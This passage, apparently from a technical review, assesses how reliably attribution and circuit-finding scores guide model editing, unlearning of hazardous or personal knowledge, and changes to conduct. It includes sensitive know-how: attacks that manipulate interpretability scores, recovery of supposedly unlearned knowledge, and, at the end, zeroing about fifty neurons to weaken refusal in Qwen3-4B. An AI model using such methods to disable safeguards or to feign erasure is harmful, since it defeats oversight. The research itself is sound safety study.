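All these results concern input features and only partly carry over to components. In the bank's altered model, the scores correctly give the effect of removing a single input. Setting tax to zero while leaving income alone would change the output greatly, although no real applicant looks like that. Setting both to zero changes it by only 0.1 × income, because the two contributions cancel. An editor who ranks inputs by absolute score would therefore remove income and tax and barely change the output. Adding up the signed scores or testing the joint removal would reveal the cancellation.

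Removing a component also puts a network into states where training did not determine its behavior, so two models can produce the same outputs on all real text and still have different removal effects. This is a reason to measure D(T) on the exact model that will be edited, and again after any further training.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, tested whether the scores of a vision network's components can be manipulated. The components were kernels, which are small filters. A standard method scores each kernel by multiplying its weights by their gradients, and keeps the top kernels as the circuit for a later channel. An attack that changed which images most strongly activate a channel left the circuits fairly intact. A second attack, CircuitBreaker, retrained the network with a penalty whenever the original top kernels still outscored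 the others. Other terms in the training loss preserved the images that most strongly activated the channel and the network's predictions. This attack changed the circuits in AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers.

It is less clear that the new scores were wrong, because retraining may alter a model's actual reasoning along with its explanation, as *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations* acknowledges. This objection is stronger for components, because retraining can move a function from one kernel to another. The attack does show that models can behave similarly and still have different scores. Most editors work on their own models with no attacker involved, so ordinary variation between prompts is a greater concern for them.

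### How much scores vary between prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of corrupting each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the estimates added further noise.

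Average scores can still be useful despite this variation. The standard error of an average over n independent prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 100 prompts, the standard error is therefore 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. But many components near the cutoff have nearly equal scores, so even a small error can change which ones the editor deletes. The spread also matters because an edit has to work on individual prompts. If effects followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, removing the connection would have no effect or strengthen the behavior on about 2% of prompts.

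To see how the noise affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the search on each. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is odd, and it would be unwise to treat the lower figure as typical.

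The settings of the search method mattered more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. But some of these comparisons involve very small, inaccurate circuits, and disagreement among those is weak evidence that accurate circuits would disagree. For indirect object identification in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts.

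The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. It also acknowledges that the index counts all connections equally, so changes in peripheral connections could hide a stable core.

### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of such a core. It uses a word-copying task in which the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The five conditions, four frequency bands and a mixed control, differed only in how common the words were. Three independent searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

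The circuits overlapped only partly, even within one frequency band, where the average Jaccard index ranged from 0.385 to 0.795 across models. Between bands, the index was lower by 0.013 to 0.032, a small but statistically reliable difference. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structures might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

Functional tests did not support that conclusion. When the researchers added connections found in only one band to those that appeared in all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. Adding random connections helped very little. Connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Of the connections found in only one band, 1% to 2% reappeared in all three searches. The same tests did detect a difference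 in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. They could still have missed very small differences, or specialization in individual features inside a component.

Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so an unstable list of members does not mean that removing the whole circuit will fail. The instability does undermine claims about individual members, because the model can do without a connection that is missing from an equally good circuit. A successful deletion must remove at least one component from every minimal sufficient set, so components that recur in every search are better candidates than those that score highly once. Even a recurring component may be unnecessary, because a search may always select the same one of two substitutes.

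### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of repeated search into a formal guarantee. Their method works with any algorithm that selects components from a dataset:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Certify a component as "in" if the probability of selecting it is reliably above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the probability of rejecting it is. Make no decision about the rest, and leave them out of the circuit.

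With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same for every dataset that someone could create with at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The default for images is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so r = 1 and the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Larger datasets can tolerate more deletion, and the reported radii reach 59.

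The theorem guarantees that the selection is stable, but not that the selected components cause the behavior. An algorithm that ignored the data and always chose the same ten heads would get a certificate for all of them. The theorem's certificates also differ from those of Hadad and colleagues, which fix the circuit and vary the inputs.

The experiments provide some evidence that stable components are also useful. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for three tasks kept perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones. On images, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. But that test showed each circuit only pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% and the full network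 7%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from a bias toward the class. All these tests measure whether a circuit is sufficient for the behavior, not what happens when it is removed.

### Why top-scored components are often general machinery

A removal effect measures how much one behavior depends on a component. If the model needs that component to produce any sensible output, the component will score highly for every behavior. Stability checks cannot expose this, because searches find such components more consistently than any others.

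Li and Subramani found this combination of high stability and low specificity. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colors mentioned in the prompt, and two sets of science questions. For each task, they identified the top-scoring 10% of components on each of 1,000 examples, then built the circuit from the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They measured the damage on 200 other examples. The table gives results for two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total score from layer to layer.

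| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The large components were consistent but not specific, because the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same parts. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. These blocks plausibly do something every task requires, such as turning tokens into useful representations. One of the three shared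 heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt.

The size of the removals also explains some of the damage. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so 10% is about 23 components. More than 90% of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of these. Removing the circuit for any task therefore removed most of the MLP blocks, and few abilities could survive that. A smaller edit might be more specific, so the gap of 0.7 points isn't necessarily a fixed property of heads and blocks.

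When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's, accuracy on the other tasks usually fell at least as much as accuracy on the target task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

The results for neurons are more encouraging for someone editing a model than the low consistency figures suggest. Removing a set of neurons that covers 4% of a typical example's circuit damaged the target task more than removing random neurons or another task's neurons did. Deletion requires this kind of specific damage, even though the set is a poor description of how the model does the task. Indirect object identification was again an exception, since removing its neurons left accuracy unchanged. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as combinations of many rarely active directions, called features.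 In Gemma 2 2B, these features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Components that serve many tasks may be concentrated in particular layers. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) scored components by the gradient directions shared by paraphrases of a prompt, then compared those directions across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Attention heads in early layers tended to serve all the tasks, while some heads in later layers served a narrower family of tasks. A high-scoring component in an early layer therefore needs more checking for side effects on other tasks.

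### The controls to demand

To interpret the effect of removing a set of components, the editor needs to know what removing similar components would do. Random sets should match the chosen set in number, type (heads or MLP blocks) and layer, because an early component can affect everything after it. The 75 copying circuits each outperformed 100 random sets of connections, but Bayat Makou and colleagues drew those connections from anywhere in the network, which makes them easy to outperform. If the chosen set contains most of a model's MLP blocks, too few remain to form a matching random set, and the editor should try smaller components.

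*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a promising comparison with matched sets can fail. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the hint when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation still responds to the hint.

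One test ranked components by their share of the hint's effect on the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components matched by layer and type. The result then failed the power check that the plan required on an independent subset, where two figures each had to reach 2.0. The ratio of top to random components was 1.85. The size of the effect divided by its spread was only 0.57, so the measurement was too noisy to show whether the effect was concentrated in a few components. Without this check, a researcher could easily have reported the first result as a discovery.

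The procedure had passed an easier test in earlier work, which studied the answers themselves and used a different kind of hint. In that test, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets. But when Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole text instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. Passing a matched control therefore supports a result only for the measurement used in that control. A failed check leaves the claim "not established" rather than disproved, since the hint might act through components or positions that the test did not cover.

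Another control repeats the procedure with shuffled labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a direction associated with the hint had a larger effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. An editor can adapt this control by dividing the prompts arbitrarily, scoring components on that division, and comparing the damage from removing the top ones with the damage from removing those selected using the real labels. This tests whether the method selects generally influential components regardless of the labels. The editor should also check that both removals change the activations by similar amounts. In the one model that passed the study's main test, the edit based on the hint was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as the control edits.

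Held-out prompts are necessary because choosing the components with the highest scores also selects some that scored high by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the hint direction had a small, statistically reliable effect on the questions used to make design choices, but its effect on the final test questions could not be distinguished from zero. Higher faithfulness scores don't always carry over to new prompts either. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

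Checking specificity then requires running the same removal on other tasks, including some closely related to the target. JuntaLearner's net score combines the results by subtracting the damage to other tasks, but a good average can hide severe damage to a single task.

All these comparisons need enough prompts, and the editor should set the threshold before seeing the results. Suppose σ is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between removing the chosen set and removing a matched one, and δ is the smallest average difference that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting δ with the usual 5% test, the number of prompts should be about

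n = (2.8 σ / δ)².

If σ equals δ, eight prompts are enough by this approximation, but if σ is five times δ, the editor needs 196.

Statistical power matters even more for showing that removing a component spares other abilities, because a noisy test will usually find no damage even when there is some. With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a single task of that size cannot rule out a loss of several points. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported the smallest advantage they had an 80% chance of detecting, which was between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. A claim that an edit has no side effects should include the same kind of figure.

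## Judging edits meant to remove knowledge

Most edits that remove knowledge don't delete components. They retrain some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until it stops giving certain answers. Researchers call this unlearning. An unlearning method works from a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which covers what it should keep. Localized methods first score parts of the model and then let the training change only the top-scored parts. If S is the chosen set of weights, each training step is

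θ_new = θ_old − η P_S u,

where θ is the full list of weights, u is the direction in which the unlearning objective pushes them, η is the step size, and P_S cancels the movement of every weight outside S.

Even an attribution score that is exactly right about removing a component may not show which weights to retrain, because retraining can give a component any output that serves the objective, and no replacement value matches that. Suppose component A contributes 1 to a behavior and component C contributes nothing. Their attribution scores, 1 and 0, are exactly right about removal. Yet training C to contribute −1 also eliminates the behavior, while leaving A's contribution in the model. Retraining A may fail if a backup component takes over.

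### Causal tracing and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, were the first to test this step thoroughly. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising that Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022 to find where a model stores a fact. It works as follows:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923 in their example.
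2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the clean outputs of a few adjacent MLP layers at one position in the text.
4. Calculate the tracing effect, the fraction of the lost probability that returns: (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

Repeating this for every layer and position, then taking the largest effect in each layer, gives one score per layer for each fact. Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They then edited each fact at each of nine layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in an MLP block so that the model completes the prompt with a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

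The size of a fact's tracing effect in a layer was a poor guide to how well an edit there would work. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This first result is weaker than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. A wider set of experiments resolves much of this objection. Hase and colleagues defined five editing problems, some closer to what causal tracing measures.

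| Problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false answer more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer that the noised prompt produced more probable |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make the true answer more probable |

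The researchers tried each problem with four methods: ROME, the related method MEMIT, which spreads its update over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%. The relationship was strongest for fact forcing, the problem most like causal tracing and the least useful in practice. Even for that problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Tracing also explained little for fact erasure, the problem closest to removing knowledge. The findings held for a second model and a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing representations instead of restoring them.

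The experiments compare layers separately for each fact. Causal tracing results averaged over many facts had pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers, and ROME works well there. But using a particular fact's scores to choose where to edit that fact failed.

### Editing where a fact is not stored

ROME and MEMIT edit facts successfully at layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, although causal tracing places many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the others add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, and they note a problem with it. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters.

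Another defense of causal tracing is that it is meant to find where a model carries information while processing a prompt, not where a change would best alter the output. Tracing could therefore locate the information correctly and still be useless for choosing where to edit. By the same reasoning, a successful edit at a location doesn't confirm that the model stored the fact there, although researchers have often used edits as confirmation.

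The importance of this result depends on the purpose of the edit. An override is good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but removing dangerous knowledge requires the old information to be gone. The success measure in these experiments covers only the output, so it can't distinguish an override from a removal. In the example of A and C, retraining C would pass, but anyone who reversed that change would get the behavior back.

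### Suppression and erasure

An edit suppresses knowledge if the model stops expressing it but its weights still contain it, whereas an edit erases knowledge if recovering it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Ordinary test questions can't distinguish the two, because the model fails to give the right answer in both cases.

Edits meant to remove knowledge often seem to suppress it instead. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors in two models' weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

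Several tests can expose suppression, and each has a weakness.

| Test | Sign of suppression | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in a format the edit did not use, such as multiple choice | The old answer returns | Passing covers only the formats tried |
| Train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations | The probe can still read the old answer | The model may no longer use what the probe finds |
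| Retrain on half of the forgotten facts and test the other half | The other half returns too | The two halves must be independent |
| Time how long full relearning takes | It is much faster than for a model that never had the knowledge | It needs such a model for comparison |
| Check which weights the edit changed | The changes miss the weights that store the knowledge | It needs a known storage location |

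The split relearning test, which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised in 2024, is uninformative if the facts follow a pattern. For example, if every forgotten athlete plays basketball, retraining the model on half of them teaches it to answer "basketball" for the rest.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows how large the difference in relearning time can be. After unlearning with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set, a model regained its original performance on that material within 50 fine-tuning steps. It took 350 steps for a model trained on strictly filtered data, and also for a model whose training had confined the knowledge to designated parameters, which the researchers then removed. This is good evidence that deleting parameters can erase knowledge, but it isn't evidence for attribution scores, because the training process fixed the location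 and the researchers didn't need scores to find it.

An editor also has to rule out general damage, because a model that can't answer anything won't give the forgotten fact either. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) therefore score relevance separately from correctness in *Where Identity Lives*. A model that has lost only the fact still names a place when asked where a forgotten person lives, even if it is the wrong one.

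### Experiments that fix the location in advance

Perhaps localization failed in earlier experiments only because the scores pointed to the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this possibility by deciding where the knowledge would go. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set, and worked with value vectors. Each neuron in an MLP block has one, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The experiment had three steps:

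1. Fine-tune the whole model on the retain set.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random, and train the model on the forget set while changing only those vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting point, once changing only the vectors that hold the knowledge and once changing only a different random 10%.

Unlearning usually damages other abilities more as it goes deeper, so comparing two locations at one arbitrary moment can favor either one. Lee and colleagues measured the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, and also the quality of forgetting when the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its starting value. Two models, four unlearning objectives and two measures gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five random seeds. None showed a reliable advantage for the true location, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With negative preference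 optimization (NPO), a common objective, the area for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one.

One objection is that these objectives train only the final output, so they may fail to use accurate information about where the knowledge is stored. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each MLP block to match the same block's output in the model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

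Five seeds can't rule out a small advantage, but the measured differences were small too. A more important limit is that both sets of vectors were random samples from the whole model, so the experiment shows that the exact neurons didn't matter, but not whether some layers are better to edit than others. Its main measures also concern outputs, so it can't show whether unlearning at the wrong location suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it.

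The same paper tested three published ways of choosing value vectors on ordinary fine-tuned models. All three did worse than random selection in both models. In OLMo2-7B, their areas ranged from 0.508 to 0.542, compared with 0.582 for random vectors.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, measured both the accuracy of localization and its usefulness for editing. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either its original weights or a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model. A localization score almost perfectly identified which had been used, with an AUC of 0.981. But unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the storage location matched the better place to edit for only 17. As in the earlier result on layers, some places were better to edit than others for reasons unrelated to where the fact was stored.

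### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used known locations for personal data, at the level of individual weights. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. With 1% or 2%, the models could not memorize enough. Training examples about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all of them, so the experimenters knew in advance where each person's details would go. Three groups made up the forget set and the other three made up the retain set.

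To measure localization precision, they scored every weight by how the unlearning method had changed it, then calculated an AUC for how well these scores separated the forget groups' weights from the rest (0.5 is no better than guessing). They tried several scores and used the most favorable one for each method. The table shows the smaller model's results for email addresses. "Tokens correct" is the share of the true answer that the model still predicted.

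| Method | Where it makes changes | Precision | Tokens correct, forget set | Tokens correct, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Early-to-middle MLP layers, based on earlier causal tracing | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | Modules chosen by their gradients | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | Anywhere | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | Only the true location | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

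Precision barely changed with the type of data or the size of the model. It never exceeded 0.501 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex or 0.516 for SimNPO. OracleGrad's precision was high only because the experimenters told it which weights to change. Its other results are more interesting because its objective is simple. It raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. In the larger model, removing email addresses with SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 28.8 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by 1.5.

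Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the removed data by training each edited model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorized. They prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details leaked. For email addresses, models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. But the link between precision and robustness has exceptions. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone and driver's license numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

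The researchers conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but their evidence lacks a control that applies OracleGrad's objective to an equal number of weights in the wrong place. Restricting the changes to about 15% of the eligible weights might help wherever those weights are, and Lee and colleagues found that editing the wrong place worked just as well on their measures. *LACUNA* doesn't refute that finding, but it tests the edited models with an attack, which the earlier study did not do. Running the control under the same attack would show whether the true location matters for erasure.

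The experiment's design also partly explains the near-chance precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Both methods select whole layers or modules, but the stored data occupied individual weights scattered evenly among the eligible weights, so choosing the right module could hardly raise precision. Precision was no higher within the chosen modules, so the updates didn't concentrate on the right weights there either.

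### When the kind of localization matters

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to the negative results by distinguishing between kinds of localization. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They suspected it favors components that extract a fact and put it into the required format, since these affect the answer most directly. They looked instead for the MLP layers that perform "fact lookup" by adding information about the subject to the residual stream before other components use it.

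To find these layers for a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For more general facts, they used patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer and then to find the MLP blocks that contribute most to the answer through those components.

They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, allowing about the same number of weights to change for each kind of localization. Three tests favored fact lookup:

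- On multiple-choice questions, which the edits had not used, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.
- Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes brought back as much as 63% of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.
- After output-tracing edits, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

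The probe result is partly expected, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers for this task. The other two tests don't share that problem. But relearning was informative only for this task, because on the others it was too easy or too hard after every kind of edit. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most localizations did about equally well.

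These results are compatible with the finding that the exact choice of neurons doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues compared two samples from the whole model, while Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the computation. Someone editing a model may need to choose the right stage, even if many sets of neurons within that stage would work.

Newer evidence from models that process images and text supports this reading. Ko and colleagues wanted a model to forget facts about particular people. Causal tracing gave high scores to some early-to-middle MLP layers and some later attention layers. To distinguish layers that store the facts from layers that pass them along, they copied weights from a model that had learned about these people into one that had not. Copying the MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what copying both kinds restored, and copying the attention weights alone restored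 58%. They then ran the same unlearning objective on different sets of layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Layers retrained | Correct about forgotten people | Correct about other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| MLP, highest tracing scores | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLP, middle scores | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLP, lowest scores | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| MLP, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, around the peak score | 74.0% | 76.5% |

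Retraining the top-scored MLP layers worked better than retraining the middle ones on both measures, which is direct evidence that tracing scores can help choose where to retrain. But a high score doesn't guarantee success, since the attention layers also scored highly and retraining them removed little. Retraining the lowest-scored or random layers made the model lose almost everything, so the low figures for forgotten people in those rows reflect general damage. The table shows only one training setup for each set of layers, which is the kind of comparison that Lee and colleagues warn about. Gentler training might have prevented the general damage.

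### Entanglement with retained knowledge

Even the right location is a poor target if the model also uses it for knowledge it should keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while holding the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and used biology articles as the forget set. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For a share of training that ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, biology articles could change only the reserved parts, and the model processed some non-biology articles with those parts switched off. The model's representations of biology and other subjects moved further apart as that share increased.

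The researchers then applied three unlearning methods without using any information about the reserved parts. At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, where the error ranges overlapped. One model with little separation did unexpectedly well under RMU, where the damage was tiny in every case.

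Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that altering the training may have changed more than entanglement. Still, their design rules out differences in data or method as the explanation, which earlier studies could not do. It also explains why two components with equal scores for the target knowledge can be very different to edit.

An editor can estimate the overlap before retraining anything. Ko and colleagues squared each weight's gradient for questions about a person's identity and for questions about what was visible in the picture, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. The language model's MLP layers had less overlap than the attention layers or the parts that process images, which was one reason to edit the MLP layers.

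Separating knowledge during pretraining doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that in-place unlearning does not survive later training and changes parameters that general abilities also use. For mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many subnetworks called experts, it instead proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can then remove.

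### Locations that move during retraining

A score describes the model before the edit, but retraining changes how the model works. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this by finding circuits repeatedly while they fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured movement by adding up the changes in the causal effect of every connection:

distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|.

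Circuits changed substantially even for tasks the models already did well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP blocks, so the circuits for skills that depend mainly on attention changed more than those for stored facts.

One experiment tested whether this makes localization useless by comparing retraining 800 top-scored components with retraining 800 random ones in the same proportions of attention and MLP components. On arithmetic, retraining either set beat retraining the whole model. The top-scored set had no substantial advantage over the random one, so limiting the number of components evidently helped regardless of which ones were chosen.

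Using attribution scores to choose which components to edit helped unlearning more for some targets than others, and the improvement was small even for stored facts, the favorable case. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell to 26.4% with components chosen by score and 28.4% with components chosen at random. Choosing by score also preserved 1.6 points more accuracy on a general science test. For induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence, the two methods differed by less than one point on both measures.

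Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and used it to choose which components to retrain in the original. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the general science test. The result suggests that location can help if it identifies the components the edited model will use, but the method requires a complete training run before the targeted retraining.

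### Scoring the update itself

A cheaper approach is to score each group of weights by what the planned update would do there. Qian and colleagues calculate the direction u in which the unlearning objective would first push the weights. For each group g, they use gradients to predict how a small step in that direction, restricted to g, would affect four things: forgetting (F), retained knowledge (R), other behavior that needs protection (P), and neutral material (N). The score is

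s(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε),

where R and P count predicted damage and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group scores highly if changing it should cause forgetting with little damage and little unrelated change. Because the score depends on the objective, two common objectives selected sets of weights with a Jaccard index of only 0.143. No single list of storage locations could have matched both. Their full method also reconsiders the selection late in training and swaps some groups if a trial run shows a benefit.

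On questions about invented authors, this method did better than ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. It beat WAGLE, an established attribution method, by 0.136 and 0.298 under the two objectives, but beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007. Random selection beat seven of the other nine methods under both objectives. On *LACUNA*, the new method beat the methods chosen for comparison under the same two objectives, but under a third the ranking changed with the type of personal data and the random seed. An editor who retrains top-scored weights should therefore also retrain a matched random set, and compare the two after trying to make the model relearn the knowledge.

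## Judging edits meant to change refusal, sycophancy and other conduct

Conduct is harder to test than knowledge because a model can decline a dangerous request, or give in to a mistaken user, in many ways. Researchers therefore often score components by their effect on the first token of the reply, and some do not then read full replies from the edited model.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

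In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) report a case in which component effects added up almost as predicted. They studied Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 MLP neurons. They measured refusal by a logit gap, which is the average logit of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average for tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They scored each neuron by multiplying how strongly its output directly shifts this gap by how much its activation changes between two versions of a prompt.

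Zeroing the 50 top-scored neurons reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 harmful prompts used to choose them. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new prompts, zeroing the top-scored neurons reduced the gap by 56.6%, so little of the effect comes from the neurons fitting the original 16 prompts by chance.

Liu and colleagues also summed the direct contributions of the 50 neurons to predict their combined effect on a linear version of the gap. They predicted a drop of 38.5 and measured 37.9. For pairs of top neurons with measurable single effects, the joint effect differed from the sum by an average of 2.2%. The architecture partly explains this agreement. Neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so removing one cannot change another's activation, and these neurons are near the end of the network, where few later layers can be affected. In Llama-3.2-3B,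 the measured effect exceeded the prediction by 11% for 50 neurons and by 37% for 1,000.

The agreement is stronger evidence that the neurons' effects add up than that the ranking is right. The sum that matched uses each neuron's whole activation, which zeroing removes, while the score uses the change in activation between prompts. The order of the top neurons also seems less reliable than the set of 50. In a comparison with gradient methods, removing the top ten reduced the gap by 56.2%, but on the 200 new prompts, removing the top ten reduced it by 1.8% and removing the top 20 reduced it by 39.7%. The paper does not explain the difference.

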